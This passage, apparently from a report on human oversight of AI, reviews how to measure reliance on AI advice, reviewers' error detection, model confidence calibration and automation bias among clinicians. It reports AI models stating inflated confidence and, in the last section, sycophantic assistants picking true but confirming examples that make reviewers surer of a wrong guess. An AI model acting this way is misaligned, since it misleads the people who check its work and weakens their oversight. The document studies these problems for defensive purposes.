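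RSR differs from the detection rate. The AI is wrong in 20 cases and the reviewer rejects its answer in three, so the detection rate is 15%. RSR is 25% because its denominator excludes the eight cases in which the reviewer made the same mistake. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how advice changes minds, but for supervision those eight errors matter as much as any others.

Suppose another reviewer gives the same first answers, but switches to the AI's answer in only 14 of the 25 cases where the AI is right and keeps the first answer in nine of the 12 where it is wrong. Final accuracy is again 78%. RAIR falls to 0.56, RSR rises to 0.75, and the detection rate triples to 45%, but this reviewer rejects 11 of the AI's correct answers instead of five. If paying an invalid claim does much more damage than rejecting a valid one, or the reverse, the two reviewers may not be equally safe, even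 though their accuracy is the same.

### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers do not agree on which of these cases to count. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, and found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take the traditional view and assess only whether people end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which uses the measures RAIR and RSR. Two take the dominance view and assess whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful.

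The views differ on the eight cases in which both the reviewer and the AI were wrong. The traditional view counts them as overreliance because the reviewer ends up with the AI's wrong answer. The appropriateness view leaves them out, and the dominance view classes them as "detrimental reliance". The dominance view also oddly labels the 20 cases in which the reviewer rightly switched as "beneficial over-reliance".

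Even within one view, overreliance can be calculated in different ways. The first reviewer accepted 17 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, which could be reported as 85% overreliance. The reviewer also abandoned nine of 12 correct answers, which would give 75%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same nine cases by all 37 initial disagreements, which gives 24%. Anyone comparing overreliance across papers therefore needs to check the denominators first. The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice, so the claims officer would score 1.33 instead of 0.75.

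Schemmer's framework also requires that the person and AI together outperform either one alone for reliance to count as appropriate, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Both reviewers in the example fail this condition, with 78% against the AI's 80%, although one catches three times as many of the AI's errors as the other. The condition is therefore a poor guide to safety when some errors matter much more than others.

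A single score for how people respond to right and wrong advice can also hide a failure to get better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

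Trust ratings are no substitute for these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about 82% of the variation in following advice unexplained. Even a perfect correlation would show only that self-reports track how much people rely on the AI, not whether they rely on it in the right cases.

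The studies in the review may not be a good guide to professional supervision. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI. In most tasks, there was a fixed right answer and participants chose whether to accept or reject advice. A crowd worker who classifies hotel reviews has little at stake and lacks years of training, so the results could overstate or understate how much a senior radiologist would defer to an AI.

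The two-step design, which 20 of the 22 studies used, can also affect the results. Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, so a study that requires it may find less overreliance than would occur in a workplace where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. But an organisation that adopted EDPS's suggestion to record decisions before showing the system's output would collect the data that RAIR and RSR require, provided it later learned which answers were right.

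When participants give no answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can use a control group to infer how often people accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the advice with others who judged the same cases without it. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case but only 10% of the advised group do, the advice has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, so the inferred acceptance rate is 75%. The method can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

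### Signal detection

A reviewer who checks 2,000 lines of AI-written code has no first answer of their own, and an organisation may not have a control group. Another approach is signal detection theory, which requires only a record of which outputs were faulty and which ones the reviewer flagged. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

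A reviewer scores a hit by flagging a faulty output and a miss by accepting one. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm. The hit rate (H) is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, so it is another name for the detection rate. The false alarm rate (F) is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Two formulas combine these rates:

Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

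Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion is the reviewer's threshold for intervening, and a higher value means the reviewer wants more evidence of a fault before flagging an output.

Suppose Ana catches 84% of faulty outputs but also flags half of the sound ones, while Ben catches 50% and flags 16% of the sound ones. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1, but Ana's criterion is −0.5 and Ben's is 0.5. Among 1,000 outputs of which 50 are faulty, Ana catches 42 and raises 475 false alarms, while Ben catches 25 and raises 152. Ben could catch more faults by flagging more readily, if the organisation has the capacity for the extra work. He would need better evidence or more skill to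 catch more without raising extra false alarms.

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) builds this into its model of people who work with decision aids. The standard formula gives the threshold as a likelihood ratio, β. This is how many times more probable the evidence must be if the output is faulty than if it is sound:

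β = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

This version assigns no penalty to correct decisions. With 50 faulty outputs in 1,000, the first fraction is 950 ÷ 50, or 19. If the penalty for a miss is 19 times the penalty for a false alarm, β is 1, and the reviewer should flag an output as soon as the evidence favours a fault at all. If the two penalties are equal, the evidence has to favour a fault by 19 to 1. A low detection rate can therefore be sensible when faults are rare and misses do little harm. It becomes a safety problem when reviewers treat harmful misses as minor.

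Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used sensitivity and the criterion to look for effects that accuracy would not reveal. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. A control group had no AI. Three groups saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 below the control group's. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion close to the control group's.

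Participants in this experiment had to detect a theme, not an error by the AI, so the results do not show how often people caught bad advice. They do show that advice can change the kinds of mistakes people make even when their overall accuracy shows no clear change. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge relevant to the task did not affect the criterion. But a word puzzle with lay participants is weak evidence about experts such as forensic analysts. Each participant completed only 20 trials, and Benk and Miller call for replication with larger samples.

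### How many seeded errors are enough?

Researchers can calculate a hit rate because they choose cases with known answers. Workplaces can calculate one by seeding errors, but a small number of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate.

If reviewers catch 16 of 20 seeded errors, the observed detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Roughly speaking, the result is compatible with any true detection rate in that range, so it cannot establish whether reviewers meet a requirement to catch 75% of serious errors. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%, which still includes 75%. Even if reviewers caught all 20 errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. They would have to catch 72 out of 72 to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%.

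The comparison test is even more demanding. If reviewers' true catch rates are 75% unaided and 65% with an assistant, an organisation would need about 330 seeded errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital department or a small benefits office is unlikely to manage that many, so it may have to pool results with others or rely on larger trials elsewhere.

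These calculations assume that every seeded error is an independent test. If ten reviewers each see the same two errors, the 20 results come from only two errors. Both might be easy to catch, and the interval would not reflect this.

Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. A wrong date is easy to plant and easy to spot, but a plausible misreading of a regulation takes expertise to write. Researchers can't plant types of error they haven't thought of.

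How often the AI is wrong during a study can also affect how much participants trust it. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, made their AI wrong in a quarter of cases because they thought an even split of right and wrong answers could lead participants to distrust it by default. Signal detection theory predicts a similar effect. If an organisation raises the share of faulty outputs from 5% to 25% during a test, the first fraction in the formula for β falls from 19 to 3. Reviewers who notice the change have good reason to flag more readily, so the test may overstate how many errors they catch on an ordinary day.

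The detection rate also depends on where in the process the organisation plants the errors. In the earlier illustration, planting errors among the outputs the assistant had flagged would give a rate of about 90%. Planting them before the assistant sees the outputs would give about 72%, which is the figure that matters for the supervision as a whole.

### Direct measures of verification

Seeded errors show whether reviewers catch faults, but not how. If a reviewer accepts a correct output, the record looks the same whether they spent ten minutes verifying it or approved it without reading it. Some studies therefore record what reviewers do before they decide.

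Han and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to see whether people compared an AI's recommendation with the evidence. Their 56 participants, who ranged from medical students to attending physicians, judged whether each of 24 chest radiographs showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The AI's recommendation was on the screen throughout and was wrong for six of the images. Half the participants could open an "evidence card" that listed which region to inspect and what to look for, but gave no diagnosis or confidence score.

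When the recommendation was wrong, participants with the card switched their gaze between the AI's output and the image 8.52 times on average, compared with 6.04 for those without it. They also looked at the image for longer (5.12 seconds compared with 4.26), although the share of their decision time spent on it did not change significantly. Both groups saw the same images, so easier cases cannot explain the difference. Han and colleagues interpret the difference as consistent with checking the evidence, but caution that frequent switching can also reflect uncertainty or a demanding interface.

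More checking did not clearly lead to better decisions. Participants rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations with the card and 51.2% without it, but Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. Participants saw the AI's answer from the start, so the study cannot show who would have been right without it. RAIR and RSR therefore cannot be calculated from its data.

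The study also recorded whether participants zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. Without the card, participants took one of these actions and then rejected the wrong recommendation in 17.3% of trials. Since they rejected 51.2% of wrong recommendations overall, they must have rejected about 34% without any recorded action, presumably because they could see enough on the image as it was. That kind of checking would not show up in click records. Participants who did take a recorded action still accepted the wrong recommendation about 40% of the time without the card and a third of the time with it.

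Studies of written advice can measure verification by recording whether people open the links provided or search the web themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) did this after asking 192 people eight difficult medical questions and giving them AI answers, half of which were wrong. One way of displaying the AI's uncertainty reduced verification without making participants agree with the AI more often, so measuring only agreement would have missed the change.

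Time is easier to record but harder to interpret, because a long review may reflect careful checking, confusion, an interruption or a wait imposed by the study. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, but the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. *Is That Clear?* (2026) made participants wait at least 20 seconds before moving on from an AI's response, so a 25-second review in that study may include only five seconds that the participant chose to spend.

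An organisation can use logs of opened sources to identify reviewers who did not check a summary against its source, but not to confirm that the others did, because a reviewer may open a file without reading it. If managers start to reward opening sources, reviewers may also learn to open them without checking them.

### Long conversations and open-ended text

Most of these measures assume a distinct piece of advice and a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that work with large language models often has neither. They propose replacement measures but don't test them on data.

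The first difficulty in measuring reliance is that conversations can be long. A reviewer might exchange 40 messages with an assistant about whether a supplier is reliable. By the end, the assistant may have influenced which risks the reviewer considers and how they describe them, without ever making a recommendation that the reviewer could accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the assistant's material people adopt over a session and scoring the influence of each turn. But a reviewer may repeat the assistant's point without having been influenced by it, either because they already believed it or because the assistant had picked it up from them. Asking reviewers for a judgement before and after the conversation would at least measure the total change, though it wouldn't show which message caused it.

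Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested whether behaviour during a conversation reveals overreliance. They asked 77 participants to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip using a chatbot whose answers contained deliberately planted, plausible misinformation. They recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and measured how much the misinformation affected the final work. Participants who relied too much on the chatbot tended to skip the task instructions at the start, copy whole sections and return to its answers repeatedly. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

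Liu and colleagues also found that some participants hesitated, asked the chatbot follow-up questions and then accepted the misinformation. Such a reviewer might look diligent in an interaction log, even though asking an assistant to confirm its own claim doesn't verify it. The patterns are correlations among participants from two universities, whom the researchers had told to use the chatbot. They have not yet been tested as a way to tell when a particular reviewer is about to miss an error.

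Reliance is also hard to measure when the AI's text is partly correct, because a person can accept one sentence and reject the next. Ibrahim and colleagues propose edit distance, which counts the changes between the AI's draft and the final version, along with measures of how similar the two are in meaning. Edit distance works badly for supervision. In the earlier example, an AI scribe dropped the "not" from a note about blood thinners. A clinician who restores the word corrects a dangerous error with a one-word edit, while a colleague who rewrites half the note for style but misses the error produces a far larger edit distance.

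The suggestion to measure acceptance component by component is more useful. If an expert splits a note into 30 claims and marks each as right or wrong, researchers can calculate a detection rate for the wrong claims and a false alarm rate for the rest. This takes a lot of expert time, and it misses omissions unless the expert also lists what the note should have contained. It would often still be worth doing for a sample of notes.

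Reliance is hardest to measure on tasks without a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging it by its outcome, such as whether users achieved their goal, and waiting days or weeks if necessary. They define overreliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome, and underreliance as not relying on it when doing so would have produced that outcome. Only the definition of underreliance considers what would have happened otherwise. Someone who follows sound career advice and then loses the job in a recession would therefore count as having overrelied, even if every alternative would have ended the same way. Conversely, a reviewer who approves a contract without reading it does not count as overreliant if no dispute ever arises. Outcomes are a poor basis for judging a single decision, though they are informative across many cases, where luck tends to even out.

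*Is That Clear?* takes a narrower approach that avoids some of these problems. It planted a violation of one of the task's constraints in the AI response, then checked whether participants' written requests for changes correctly described the violation. It did not count acceptance by itself as overreliance, or a request for changes by itself as a catch, because participants might have preferred something different. An organisation could similarly ask for a travel plan that costs less than £500, plant a hotel that breaks the budget, and see who points it out. This would measure whether reviewers notice a fault that anyone could verify, but not whether the plan is a good one.

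## Experiments on AI that sounds surer than it should

Suppose an assistant summarises 100 contracts and labels every summary 95% certain. Eighty of the summaries are right, but the reviewer believes that about 90 are. The assistant's stated confidence is therefore 95%, its accuracy is 80%, and the reviewer's confidence in it is about 90%. The reviewer's confidence can differ from the label because people also respond to the tone and length of an answer.

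A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words or word fragments, called tokens. Users rarely see these probabilities, but researchers can use them to read off how much probability the model gave to answer B rather than A, C or D. This token probability can differ a good deal from the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, calculate by sorting answers into bands by confidence. Each band has a gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, and ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

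ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in band − accuracy in band|

Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 60%, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, usually written as 0.11.

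The formula ignores the direction of each gap. This assistant is overconfident in the upper band and slightly underconfident in the lower one. Comparing its overall average confidence (81%) with its overall accuracy (74%) would show a gap of only seven points, because the two errors partly cancel out. If a reviewer checks only the less certain answers, the 12 wrong answers in the upper band matter more than either figure, because nobody will check them.

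ECE also doesn't show how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which the area under the curve (AUC) measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If every answer within a band has the same score and ties count as half, the assistant in the example has an AUC of 0.59.

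### Stated confidence in 2026 models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six AI labs in two conditions, labelled "clean" and "buried". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for nearly all its answers. In the clean condition, it gave 123 such answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. In the buried condition, 118 of its 123 scored answers were at this level, with an average confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one.

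If an organisation had used GPT-5.6 Sol in the buried condition and asked people to review only the answers scored below 90%, the reviewers would have read five answers and found four errors. The low scores were informative, but the other 22 wrong answers would have passed without review.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not reliably better calibrated. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best (0.103) and was consistently underconfident, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst (0.367). Two models beat the benchmark's human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally produced better scores.

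Models with the same expected calibration error (ECE) can differ greatly in how trustworthy their most confident answers are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an ECE of 0.12, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 and Gemini 3.1's was 0.12. Most of the models were badly overconfident when they reported high confidence, and the paper warns against using it as a safety threshold for them.

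The widest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy in these tests come from small models on tasks that are too hard for them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited open models with one to eight billion parameters, which organisations may choose for cost or privacy. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions, the five main models got only 16% to 29% right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities, which would therefore have given a better warning. On four easier tasks, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than token probability. The large gaps therefore can't be assumed to apply to frontier models, or even to the same small models on easy work.

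On easy questions, stated confidence can be quite informative. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash trivia questions. Both models got just over 90% of the 99 questions they kept right. Their ECEs were 0.048 and 0.029, and their AUCs were about 0.94 and 0.96. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors.

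Meyer and colleagues then kept each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again, using different wording. Depending on the model and the wording, confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of answers. An organisation that uses such a threshold to route work could therefore change which cases people review just by editing a prompt.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites two explanations from earlier research for why models sound surer than they should. One is that models learn from many forum posts in which the questions sound certain and the answers often contain hedges, so confident wording is a poor sign of a correct answer. The other is preference training, in which people compare a model's responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If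 they prefer answers that sound certain, training will reward certainty whether or not it is justified.

Researchers reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval made evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers. This fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model can also become more persuasive by arguing better, without sounding surer.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that inflate a model's confidence rating. They had two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged and asked for the rating again. In some cases the new rating was much lower, and they used these cases to trace which components had pushed up the original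 rating.

Most of the effect came from a small set of components in the middle and later layers of each model. Cutting fewer than 0.6% of the model's connections removed 74% to 79% of its internal preference for high ratings over low ones. Adjusting ten components while the models ran reduced ECE on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. A similar adjustment also worked in a larger, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

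A lower ECE does not always mean more useful scores, since a model can lower its ECE by giving every answer the same modest rating. This may explain part of the Llama result. The setting with an ECE of 0.020 had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a milder setting with an ECE of 0.063 (0.146). The experiment also shows where the inflation occurs but not why training produced it. Organisations that rent a closed model cannot make such adjustments themselves.

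### What readers take away

Steyvers and colleagues measured readers' confidence by showing them a question with a model's answer and explanation, then asking how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants never saw the token probabilities. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and 301 people took part across its two main experiments.

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, about the same as the assistant in the worked example. On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' usual wording thus did not convey information about uncertainty that was available in their token probabilities.

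Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations raised confidence more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", but the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The models are now old, and the gap may be larger or smaller today. The effect of length may well persist, since it reflects how people respond to explanations.

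How often a model's strongly worded answers are wrong varies with the language and the model. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to express certainty or doubt. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. About half of the smallest Llama model's strongly worded answers were wrong.

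To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual participants for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, but participants also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English.

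Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate "overreliance risk". For GPT-4o, the estimate is about 12% in Japanese (79% × 15%) and 7% in English. It covers only strongly worded answers, combines error rates from one set of questions with reliance rates from another, and assumes that people rely on these answers equally often whether they are right or wrong. Participants saw only the openings of answers, so the experiment did not observe anyone accepting a complete wrong answer.

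An assistant can convey certainty without claiming it. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier findings that models rarely express confidence unless prompted, and that people rely more on plain answers than on emphatic ones. A check for phrases such as "I'm certain" would therefore miss much of the problem.

### When professionals get wrong advice

Most of these participants had little expertise with which to judge the AI's answer. Radiologists have that expertise, but they also followed wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that EDPS cites. For each mammogram, the 27 radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

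| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves and told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product. The results therefore show how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to AI, but not how often a real product would mislead them. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions.

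Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that did have an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, they detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. An unmarked image seems to have reassured them, much as a plain answer reassures readers of text. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so it can't show whether screening readers using AI would miss more cancers overall.

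Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where the AI marked harmless features of brain scans as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it, while the most experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure is based on just 30 readings. Because the AI had marked a specific spot, an expert could check and dismiss it.

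A wrong diagnosis written in fluent prose may be harder to check. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult them.

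Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 28 points on each of them.

Training did not prevent the harm in this trial. As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better alone. Sánchez mentions another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of the problem may therefore be how people take advice in general.

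### Does displaying a score help?

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that, after the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. The EDPS checklist also calls for displaying confidence scores. Displayed scores can help reviewers only if low scores tend to accompany wrong outputs and reviewers have a better way to reach an answer.

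Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested what happens when an AI's risk estimate is wrong. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases in text form, each with a percentage labelled "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a written interpretation. For each case, one version of the percentage agreed with expert opinion and another was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

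Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. More advanced residents barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. In malignant cases, the less experienced residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was misleading. The estimate was a percentage risk of cancer, not the AI's confidence in its own answer, although a hurried reader could easily treat the two alike. Every case included an estimate, so the study does not show whether residents would have done better without one.

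*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown as a number with a traffic-light colour. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

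The trial tested the cues together, so its results can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure, the rating and the colour. The test may also have been easy for the rating models, because the researchers had inserted the errors and a model that could work out the right diagnosis could flag them. When a model makes an error on its own, other models may make the same one. Meyer and colleagues found a related problem when they asked the same model three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers every time, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. If the colour were based on an agreement score, those errors would be marked green.

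Even when an AI's wording matches its confidence, people may not make better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the judgements for which the wording happened to fit the token probability, to simulate an assistant whose wording matched its confidence. Readers' calibration and AUC both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

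Their lack of expertise explains this fairly well. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They were better at telling when to doubt the model but had no better answer to give. A reviewer who can open the contract or order another test is in a stronger position, provided the display prompts them to do so. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, one way of showing uncertainty made people verify less.

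Unlike case-by-case scores, general warnings don't tell a reviewer which output to check. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### What a checklist would have to ask about the score

Before reviewers rely on a score, an organisation should be able to answer these questions:

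1. What does the number measure? It could be the chance that the answer is right, the risk of a disease, a token probability or the agreement between several models.
2. How often are the most confident outputs wrong on the organisation's own cases? A good ECE on trivia is weak evidence about benefits claims, and an overall ECE can hide errors in the top band.
3. Do wrong outputs tend to get lower scores than right ones?
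4. Has anyone repeated these tests since the model or the prompt last changed?
5. What happens when the score is missing? With one wording, Karmakar and Chatterjee got a usable number from Mistral-7B in fewer than 5% of replies on three of their five datasets.
6. What can reviewers do about a low score, and does anyone check a random sample of the high ones?
7. Do reviewers catch more errors with the score than without it, including errors that carry a high score?

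Answering the second question requires a reliable record of which outputs were right and a fair number of cases. After Meyer and colleagues corrected several entries in their answer key, the models looked noticeably better calibrated. If an organisation checks 100 outputs from the top band and finds five errors, the 95% confidence interval for the band's accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%.

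## Experiments on AI that agrees with its reviewer

In most of the experiments on false confidence, researchers fixed the AI's answer before anyone saw it. A conversational assistant responds to what the reviewer writes, so the reviewer's questions and objections can change the evidence it provides. Suppose an auditor suspects a supplier of overcharging and asks an assistant for examples. The assistant returns five genuine invoices with inflated prices, but these don't show whether the supplier's other 995 invoices are correct. If the auditor had asked for signs of honest billing, the assistant might have returned five correctly priced invoices instead.

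### How true examples can mislead

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how examples like these can make a perfectly logical person surer without bringing them nearer the truth:

1. A person sees some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀).
2. The person picks one explanation, h*, and tells the assistant.
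3. The assistant replies with an example, d₁. An unbiased assistant ignores h* and draws the example from whatever process really produces the data. A sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect if h* were true.
4. The person doesn't know this and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities: p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

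Repeating these steps with an unbiased assistant leads to the true explanation, as long as the person is already considering it. A sycophantic assistant instead selects examples based on the person's guess, and those examples then seem to confirm it.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a run of late payments came from a software fault and a 40% chance that it came from staff error. The actual cause was staff error, but the reviewer mentions the software fault, and the assistant picks records that are each four times as likely under a software fault as under staff error. The first record raises the reviewer's belief in a software fault from 60% to 86%, the second to 96% and the third to 99%.

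Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief in each explanation across many people does not change. If 60 of 100 reviewers suggest a software fault and 40 suggest staff error, they will still be split about 60 to 40 after many examples, but nearly all of them will be sure. This result assumes that people suggest each explanation in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If all 100 suggested the explanation they thought likelier, the group would drift towards the software fault, even though that explanation is wrong.

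The reviewer's only mistake is to treat the examples as independent evidence. The argument holds even if the reviewer is unbiased and the assistant says nothing false.

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two".

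| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions about choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

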